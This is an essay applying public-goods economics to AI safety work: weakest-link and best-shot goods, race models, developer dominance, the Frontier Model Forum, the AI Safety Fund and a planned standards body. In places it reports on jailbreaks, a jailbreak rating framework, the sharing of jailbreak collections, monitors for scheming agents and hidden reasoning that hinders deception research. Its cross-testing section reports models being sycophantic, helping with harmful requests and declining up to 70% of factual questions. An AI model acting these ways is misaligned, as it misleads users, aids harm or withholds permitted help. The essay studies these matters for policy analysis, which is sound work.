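These examples assume that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two kinds of public goods for which they don't. The level of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution, as with a dike around an island, which protects everyone only as well as its lowest stretch. The level of a best-shot good equals the largest contribution, as when several teams look for one important discovery.

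The two invented industries from the voluntary-giving example show how much this matters.

| What determines the level | Five equal developers | One large and four small developers | Best level for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of contributions | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| The largest contribution | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| The smallest contribution | At most 1 | At most 0.25 | 1 |

Each developer's **test coverage** mostly adds to the others'. If one developer writes tests for biological risks and another for cyberattacks, anyone can use both sets, so the earlier results apply except where two developers write the same test. Varian found that adding equal members to such a group raises the best total but not the total they supply. A sixth equal developer would raise the best total from 25 to 36, while the industry would still supply 1.

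A new research method is closer to a best-shot good, because once somebody publishes a reliable way to find hidden flaws in a model, a less reliable way adds little. Hirshleifer found that groups undersupply best-shot goods even more than goods for which contributions add up. In Varian's simpler model, the two kinds of good have the same outcome, because only one party contributes in either case. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the different rules on people and found that free riding was greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link goods, as the theory predicted.

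A best-shot good needs only one willing supplier. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, used this to argue that governments might pay for the technical work of making a superintelligent AI safe. It drew on the economist Scott Barrett, who classed asteroid defence as a good that needs only a "single best effort". A country that can stop an asteroid will probably do it whether or not others help. AI Impacts expected a substantial attempt at the technical problem for the same reason, but only if countries weren't racing each other.

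That condition is demanding for companies, because some safety research also helps rivals build stronger models. AI Impacts also classed holding back from such a race separately, as "mutual restraint", along with the non-use of nuclear weapons. No single country can supply restraint for the others.

Few goods are purely best-shot. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, point out that the world benefited from having both Salk's and Sabin's polio vaccines. They call a good "better-shot" if the largest contribution matters most but smaller ones still help. In one of their three-player examples, the total payoff is highest, at 22, when two players contribute fully and the third contributes nothing. It is 21 when all three contribute fully. For research methods, then, it may be best for only a small group of developers to contribute, and a campaign to sign up every company could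 waste money.

**Safeguards against misuse** are closer to a weakest-link good. A person whom one model refuses to help can try another, so the public is only about as safe as the least protected capable model allows. Equal developers supply more of this good. With a = 1, each is willing to provide safeguards up to a level of 1 as long as the others do, and 1 is also the best level for the group. In the uneven industry, the small developers stop at 0.25, and the large one gains nothing by going further alone. Dominance therefore lowers supply from 1 to 0.25, whereas it raised supply from 1 to 9 for the other goods.

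Even the equal developers could get stuck at a lower level of contribution, because nobody benefits from exceeding the lowest contribution. Varian suggests that they can easily avoid this by committing one after another, since each can safely choose the higher level knowing that the next will match it. Committing in sequence helps with weakest-link goods, although it can reduce the supply of goods that depend on total contributions.

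The large developer in the uneven industry also has a reason to pay the others. It nets 2.75 when everyone is at 0.25 and would net 5 if everyone were at 1. The move to 1 would leave each small developer 0.25 worse off. The large one could compensate all four for a total of 1 and still be 1.25 better off. Caparrós and Finus proved more generally that without payments, cooperation on a weakest-link good fails among unequal players, but with the right payments even an agreement that includes everyone can be stable. Their model covers only payments in money, but developers might prefer to help in kind, for instance by sharing the design of a good filter.

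In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI reported that the cost of defeating leading developers' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. That gap is bad for protection against misuse, but it is also hard to reconcile with a pure weakest-link model, in which no developer would do much more than the least careful one. Perhaps strong safeguards also bring private rewards such as customers' trust. Or protection against misuse may be what Arce and Sandler call a "weaker-link" good, meaning that the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still add something. For example, a well-protected model reduces the danger if it is more capable than the poorly protected ones.

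The type of good also affects which laws would help. When the parties' efforts add up, Varian finds that it is enough to hold the party that can prevent failures at the lowest cost liable for the harm to others. This liability generally doesn't work for weakest-link goods, because everyone has to make an effort. For those, he recommends setting a required level of care and holding parties liable only if they fall below it. This standard also gives the parties a single level to aim for among the many possible ones.

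### Settling who pays

Even when a coalition is worth forming, the developers have to decide who will be in it. Without rivalry, any three of the five could have paid for the test suite, which allows ten coalitions. With rivalry, any four could have paid, which allows five. In every case, the payers gain 1 or less and the free riders at least 4. Each developer therefore wants the suite to exist but wants the others to pay for it.

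The developers may also end up with nothing. If no developer expects the others to sign up, signing up alone achieves nothing, so all of them staying out is also a stable outcome. Arce and Sandler call this kind of situation, in which nothing singles out who should pay, the "curse of symmetry", a term from the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

In one example with two players, only one needs to pay. The one who pays nets 1 and the other nets 3. If both pay, they net 2 each, and if neither pays, they get nothing. When each player privately tosses a coin to decide whether to pay, there is a one-in-four chance that neither pays, and the average payoff is 1.5. If they instead toss one coin together to choose who pays, the average rises to 2. The player chosen to pay has no reason to back out, since paying gives it 1 and refusing gives it nothing.

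Any public rule could replace the coin. Arce and Sandler mention drivers at a crossing who give way to the car on the right, and peacekeeping missions in which nearby countries provide more of the troops. Developers could divide safety work by subject, or take turns if they expect to keep dealing with one another.

Arce and Sandler also propose a more elaborate arrangement, in which a mediator tells each player privately how much to contribute. Each player knows how likely the various instructions are but doesn't know what the other was told. In a weaker-link game, this raises the average payoff to 3.67, while no player can get more than 3 in the ordinary equilibria. However, the arrangement would be hard to rely on.

 

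Such a scheme is fragile. If the mediator tells a player to contribute two units, that player expects the same payoff, 3.25, whether it contributes two units, one or none.

Differences between the players make it easier to settle who contributes. When Arce and Sandler halve one player's costs in the same game, they eliminate the outcome in which the other player contributes alone. Likewise, a developer that already employs specialists in some kind of testing is the obvious one to do that testing, even if it isn't the largest.

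Somebody still has to bring the parties together. Arce and Sandler draw on the idea of a political entrepreneur, who organises a group's contributions and keeps part of the gain. The entrepreneur settles what each member expects the others to do, and a government, a charity or an industry body could do that as well as a leading developer could.

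## Does any developer dominate, and what does each give away or keep?

The theory of a dominant supplier applies only if one developer is far ahead of the others, and it isn't obvious that any AI developer is. No single company leads in model capability, revenue and computing power. Even a company that led in all three might share no safety work.

### Capability, revenue and computing power

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from over 50 benchmarks into one index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

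The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times. But that includes changes between models from the same company, and OpenAI often overtook itself. Its o1-mini lost the top spot to o1 after 96 days, so the company led for 194 days in a row. Going by the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI also led from June 2025 to June 2026, apart from about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

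One company was narrowly ahead for most of that year. In June 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0, with an uncertainty of several points on each score. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average.

Anthropic has only recently taken the lead in revenue. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026), and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was about $10 billion, according to an unnamed person whom Bloomberg cites in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

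Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI may be smaller than it appears, because Anthropic books the full value of certain sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. The lead could also reverse again. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of $13 billion in August 2025, while Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion over that year.

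Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The table lists these estimates beside a leading model from each company.

| Developer | Leading model by June 2026 and its index score | Computing power, millions of H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
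| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155.1 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 161.0 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 154.6 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, 148.9 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the figures are often based on electricity capacity or spending, with some guesswork. Google DeepMind could well be using more compute than OpenAI. On the central estimates, OpenAI used 28% of the five companies' total. This was about 11% of the AI compute running worldwide, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates at 16 million H100-equivalents.

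None of these leads is very large. The widest gap between first and second on any of the three measures is in quarterly revenue, where Anthropic's was 1.7 times OpenAI's. In the earlier example of voluntary giving, a developer that could commit first paid for shared work only if its interest in the work was more than twice the runner-up's. However, revenue is a poor measure of interest in safety, and Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies with other large businesses.

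In the coercive version of hegemonic stability theory, the leader must control something the others can't do without. For AI developers, that is most likely chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A data centre's owner could make safety testing a condition of renting its chips, even if another company has the best model.

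### What developers release

The next table gives examples of safety work that six developers made public in 2025, with Alibaba representing China's leading developers. The list is a sample, so it can show what kinds of work companies share but not which companies share the most.

| Developer | Released in 2025 | What a rival can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Petri and Bloom, open-source tools for testing how models behave | Run them on its own models |
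| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard, open models that check content against a policy the user writes | Use them as a filter, with its own rules |
| Google DeepMind | ShieldGemma 2, an open filter for images; Gemma Scope 2, tools for studying the inside of Gemma models | Use the filter; learn from the tools, which work only on Gemma |
| Meta | Llama Guard 4, an open filter; LlamaFirewall, software that protects AI agents from attack | Use or adapt both |
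| xAI | A framework for managing risk | Read it and copy the approach |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard, open filters covering 119 languages | Use or adapt them |

Petri is probably the closest match here to the shared safety test in the earlier examples. One AI model acts as the auditor and holds long simulated conversations with the model under test, using invented users and tools. Another model then grades the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic tried it on 14 models from several companies.

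Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, when its revenue was well below OpenAI's and an OpenAI model led Epoch's index. Meta and Alibaba gave away useful filters, though neither led on any of the three measures. These examples count against the idea that shared work comes mainly from the dominant developer, but they are too few to show how much each company supplies.

Developers also provide money and access to outside researchers. Anthropic runs a fellowship that gives outsiders a stipend, computing power and supervision for safety research. In late 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health, and it has put money into the UK government's Alignment Project.

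Published research is easier to count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* reviewed the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted the 80 that concerned safe AI development into nine approaches. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) covered five companies and six universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. It also found that the companies focused increasingly on aligning and testing models before release, and less on problems that appear afterwards.

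Most of the difference between 80 and 1,178 comes from who and what the researchers chose to include. A count also gives a minor paper the same weight as a method that every developer adopts. Testing the prediction that a leader pays more than its share requires spending figures, and developers don't routinely publish what they spend on work that others can use.

### Why give work to a rival?

When spending on a public good also brings the spender a private benefit, economists call that benefit a joint product. In the earlier example, a developer that built the safety test alone lost $6 million. If publishing the test also brought in customers and recruits worth $7 million, the developer would build it without help. Even a small developer can then provide a public good alone, which Olson thought only a big beneficiary would do.

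Reputation is the obvious joint product of publishing a safety test. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that they won't pay extra for safety they can't see. A public test makes safety easier to see, so a developer that expects to do well has a reason to publish one. Petri fits this motive rather well, since Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly tied with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the safest model in the first trial. That result also gives buyers a reason to want someone other than Anthropic to run the test.

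Business customers may care about safety more than individuals do. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on a developer's AI bear some of the cost when it goes wrong, so the developer can charge them more for a safer system. This gives developers a reason to invest in safety but not to share it, because none could charge extra for safeguards that every rival also had.

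Recruitment is the motive that best fits Anthropic's fellowships. Outsiders work with its staff for months, which lets the company assess them as potential hires, and it has hired some of them. Anthropic's rivals can still read the resulting papers.

Some companies give away filters to make their free models more attractive. Meta, Google and Alibaba all publish models that anyone can download and run, and a business may hesitate to use one without protection against harmful requests. This gives the companies a reason to share filters even if they have no concern for rivals, and it suggests that the supply of filters depends on whether they keep publishing models.

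Releasing a tool can also bring free improvements. OpenAI developed its safeguard models with ROOST, a non-profit that builds open safety tools. ROOST set up a community where users could compare experiences. A company can learn from these users how its filter fails in settings its own staff would not have tested. This works much better for widely used software than for an expensive one-off study.

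A developer may also hope that its own practices become the standard. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within about eight months, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish one. Companies that already had a framework faced little extra work. But several companies had produced such frameworks by then, so it is hard to say how much influence Anthropic gained by going first.

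Fear of a shared disaster is the motive that best fits the public-goods theory. If somebody built a nuclear weapon with help from one company's model, the public would probably blame other developers too. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons that it had developed with the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. It said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

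This motive may be weaker than it sounds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a catastrophe that destroys every developer's future profits, whoever causes it. With three identical developers, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, because the other two-thirds falls on its rivals. None of the model's developers counts harm to the public.

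Finally, a leader might share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models competition over dangerous technology in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The laggard keeps the agreement because it wants to keep receiving discoveries. This could give a leader a reason to share with a rival even when it would gain nothing from reputation. The releases in the table don't fit this explanation, though, because they came with no such condition.

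### Why keep it back?

Blomquist and colleagues worried that safety tools can also help build stronger models. The best-known case is training with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI then used it to make its language models follow instructions, and it became a central part of ChatGPT. A company that discovers something similar today has a strong reason to keep it secret for a while.

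Security is a better reason for withholding safety work. An attacker who has a copy of a filter can try millions of prompts against it in private and use the ones that work. In early 2025 Anthropic published its method for training filters to block attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but not the filters it runs on its own products. That let rivals copy the method without giving attackers Anthropic's own filters to practise on. For this kind of work, a developer can keep something back without other developers losing much.

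Withholding information for commercial advantage is harder to defend on safety grounds. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI hid the raw text from users and listed competitive advantage among its reasons, since a rival could have trained its own model on that text. Hiding it also made independent safety research harder, because outside researchers could have used the reasoning to look for signs of deception.

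Google DeepMind seems to have moved in the same direction. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, mostly from unnamed current and former staff, that the company had made it harder to publish research by holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and requiring approval from more people. One employee said the company had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. A person close to the company denied that it blocks such papers and said it gives the affected firm time to fix the flaw first.

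The *Financial Times* report is credible on the general tightening, but it doesn't show a retreat from safety research. The same month, Google DeepMind published a long paper on its approach to making advanced AI safe, and it released Gemma Scope 2 that December. The rules probably delay work most when a competitor could use it to improve its models, and that would still include some of the most useful safety research.

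### The race argument

Competition could affect how much safety work developers do, as well as whether they share it. Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, write that ordinary companies are careful because customers prefer safe products, courts award damages, and regulators set rules. They think all three incentives are weaker for AI because customers know little about the risks, much of the harm falls on third parties, and regulators struggle to understand the technology.

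Competition makes things worse if coming first is worth more than coming second, because a company gains by moving money from safety to speed. Its rivals can then expect to place lower, so they do the same. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because the companies would have preferred that they all stay careful.

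They don't claim that it must happen. The argument requires at least a moderate advantage to being first, and in many industries latecomers do better because they can learn from the pioneer. Drug companies also hurry to market without abandoning safety, and Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation and liability make failures expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar pressure on today's developers, who risk losing customers to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing.

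Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already put the race into a small model, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate. Each developer has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system causes no disaster. Safety slows it down, so its score in the race is

score = c − s

The developer with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, the winner's expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e) × s, where e measures how much a developer minds losing. At e = 0 a developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

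Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ. The runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. It will stay behind only if that is no better than losing safely:

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s

This rearranges to s ≤ Δ / e, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ / e and still win. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With the same e and a lead of 0.5 or more, it can be completely safe and still win.

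Adding developers makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and μ, and μ is less than e, the average chance of disaster with n developers is

1 − μ / (e × (n + 1))

For μ = 0.6 and e = 1, that gives 80% with two developers and 90% with five.

This argument for dominance differs from Kindleberger's. A developer far ahead has room to work on its own safety and doesn't have to fund anyone else's. The argument also gives the leader a respectable reason for secrecy. If publishing a method that also improves performance cut the lead in the example from 0.2 to 0.1, the winner's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. By this argument, the tiny gaps at the top of Epoch's index are bad for safety.

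*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people are more likely to choose unsafe development when they are behind. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and their choices also depended on their opponent's earlier ones. But these were individuals playing a game, and companies may behave differently because they have lawyers, customers and a future to worry about.

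In theory, too, the laggard doesn't always cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states competing over a risky technology. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Gan uses a model to estimate how much of the hurry comes from competition. It covers the period between AI that automates programming for AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months if a rule bound them all to the pace that is best for them as a group. The chance of catastrophe is 75% with competition and 4.1% under the rule.

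The 75% chance of catastrophe is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also chose how strongly the developers respond to the prize so that they would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that real developers are racing, but it can be used to compare remedies. If every developer in the model used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%, a much smaller reduction than from slowing down.

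### Can shared safety work lead to more risk?

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* uses a puzzle to introduce a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the puzzle, somebody discovers a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tells every developer, but a few years later the developers' systems are as dangerous as before. SPT stands for "safety-performance tradeoff", which means that a developer that accepts more risk can build a more capable system.

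The discovery makes a system safer at any given level of performance. But it also lets each developer increase performance at the same risk as before, and its rivals are doing so. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, drivers with seatbelts may drive a little faster, which usually offsets only part of the safety benefit. Competition strengthens the effect, and in some versions of the model it eliminates the benefit.

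The effect of shared safety work depends on how much risk developers already take. If they take so much that more performance is prohibitively expensive, they won't trade the extra safety for performance, so all of it goes to reducing risk. If they are fairly careful, a small safety improvement may only encourage them to pursue more performance, and only a large one guarantees safer systems. Shared safety work may therefore do the most good among the least careful developers.

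In the model, sharing safety work can raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation calls that case highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions. The more realistic worry is that people who fund shared safety work will get less safety than they expected.

Government subsidies for careful developers don't reliably solve this either, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), particularly when those developers aren't much more careful than their competitors.

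Armstrong's model gives a more optimistic result for the same puzzle. Let k be the speed that a developer gives up for each unit of safety, so that its score is c − k × s. The same steps as before give a safety level of Δ / (k × e). In the example with a lead of 0.2, a shared discovery that halves k raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, while the leader gives up the same amount of speed as before.

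The two models differ on what developers do with a safety improvement. In Armstrong's, the leader gives up as much speed as it can without losing, and the improvement gives it more safety for the same loss of speed. In Trager's, developers can turn the improvement into performance, and rivalry pushes them to do it. Which model is more accurate may depend on the type of safety work. A better filter against misuse could let a company release an AI model it would otherwise have held back. A test that reveals a new danger is harder to turn into performance, though passing it might make a company more willing to take risks.

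Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give another reason for optimism. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to advance their capabilities, at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger until the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. After that, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

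Fudenberg and Koh compare two futures for firms that start level with safety knowledge: both race for ever, or both keep pace with it. If the rate of disaster is a constant λ beyond the safe line, keeping pace together pays at least as well when

λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth both would get from racing. With α − β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, a disaster rate of 5% a year is enough to make restraint worthwhile for both. If safety knowledge moves at 0.8, a rate of 2% is enough, because waiting for it means giving up less profit. Faster safety progress therefore favours restraint in this model, whereas in Trager's it may encourage risk.

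The firms may race even when both would do better by holding back. Over a middle range of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, so the firms could settle on either. Racing remains possible even if safety progress is very fast. In this model, safety knowledge also arrives by itself, so nobody has to decide whether to pay for it.

Rivals can also learn from published evaluations how capable a model is, and theorists disagree about whether that is good. In Armstrong's model, knowing everyone's position can raise the danger, because a developer that learns a rival is close behind will cut back on safety. Fudenberg and Koh conclude the opposite, because if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, one can build a lead before the other reacts, which makes it harder to agree to go slowly.

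The difference is mostly about timing. Armstrong's developers choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up or pause at any time. Real developers look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, since they release models every few months and watch one another closely. Disclosing capabilities therefore probably helps them hold back more often than it frightens them into cutting corners. But this depends on prompt disclosure, because a company that publishes its test results only when it releases a model may by then be using a much stronger one internally.

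## What do competing developers supply together?

Rival developers also pay for some safety work jointly, much of it through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* calls xAI the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, although the leading Chinese developers aren't members either.

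The Forum is small and funded by its members' fees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, the latter an average of half a million dollars per member. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that it has a record of working on safety. The board consists of the members' policy and safety staff, so the companies that fund the Forum also decide what it does.

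### What the Forum publishes and what it keeps inside

The Frontier Model Forum mostly gives outsiders written advice. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as how outside assessors should examine a developer and how to set the capability level that calls for stronger safeguards. Anyone can read and copy them, but they cost little to produce and largely describe what members already do.

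A more ambitious publication followed in autumn 2026. Companies had no common way to judge the seriousness of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a method for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. An assessor scores each one from zero to three on four things: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical.

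The framework gives the most weight to how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to help knock a website offline. Attackers can already buy that service, so the jailbreak scores zero on the first measure unless the model does the job better. The Forum asked for comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime. It still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, because a common scale is of little use if they don't.

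The Frontier Model Forum's members share more sensitive material only with each other. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to exchange information on flaws in their models, on people trying to attack or steal the models, and on dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, they have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum doesn't say how many items they exchanged, so outsiders can't tell whether members share material regularly or have shared only a few files.

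Publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep this exchange closed. But keeping it closed also leaves non-members worse protected. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

Some of the sharing also protects the members' business. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. A competitor can train its own model on those results, a practice called distillation. Stopping distillation could help safety because the new model may lack the original's safeguards, but the three companies would want to stop it for commercial reasons anyway. Their cooperation on this is therefore weak evidence that they would cooperate on safety work with no commercial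 benefit.

### What the AI Safety Fund has paid for

The members' other main project is the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) announced the fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million from the four founding companies and four charitable donors: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the McGovern and Packard foundations. The announcement didn't give the companies' share of the total.

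The four companies presented the fund as part of keeping a promise they had made to the White House earlier in 2023 to make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws in their models.

The fund has paid out two rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients for tests of biological risk, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deception by AI. The second gave over $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists among the second-round recipients Apollo Research, for monitors that look for scheming by AI agents, and Morgan State University, for comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

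The Forum now describes the fund as a $12 million initiative, which would leave about $2.8 million after both rounds, less any running costs. The Forum intends to spend the rest on narrow research projects. The fund has also been slow. It invited proposals for the second round in late 2024 and announced the winners in December 2025. In between, several generations of models came out, and the institute that managed the fund announced that it was closing.

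SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, used a grant from the fund for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many involving laboratory photographs. In results published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. Through the fund, OpenAI had helped to pay for a test that produced an alarming result about its own model. xAI, which isn't among the fund's listed supporters, used the same test on Grok 4. This is free riding, but it cost the donors nothing and gave people more information about Grok.

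The sums are tiny by industry standards. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone took in $12 million in revenue about every hour and a half. The companies were much smaller when they set up the fund, but it has since grown only from "more than $10 million" to $12 million.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, two Forum members, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models. This avoided the problem a filter had caused in *AIR-BENCH Live*.

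Anthropic mainly tested how the models behaved in invented situations. It found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, showed some sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often but also made up more false answers.

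These results don't amount to a ranking. Each company chose tests it had built while studying its own models, so the tests may have suited some models better than others. The situations were artificial, and neither company tested the other's unreleased models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the findings were published, so part of the comparison was already out of date.

Even so, the exchange avoided free riding because each company got access to the other's models in return for letting its own be tested. It went ahead although the two were on poor terms commercially. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer for breaking its terms of use, but said it would keep access open for safety testing.

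It isn't clear whether the companies have repeated the exercise. A developer can test a rival's public model on its own, as Anthropic did when it tried Petri on models from several companies, but it needs the rival's cooperation to get the safeguards relaxed. Exchanges in pairs also become cumbersome as the group grows, since five developers would need ten agreements and twenty sets of tests. With a shared testing body, each developer would submit its model only once.

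### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattack, and for deception. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral, developers would pay for the body, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats.

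Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The rule would cover foreign and open models but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Hassabis didn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably within a day or so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted something stronger. He had argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the legal power to block unsafe models.

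On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, told journalists in Washington that the three companies had been cooperating on safety for several weeks. He gave no details, according to a Greek report on the briefing (InfoCom, *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI*, 2026).

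On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed people, reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They reportedly hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) relayed the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and noted that The Next Web had not verified it.

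Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarizes the same report more fully in Chinese. SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for how developers report safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some in the group doubted it had the resources to do all the testing frontier models need.

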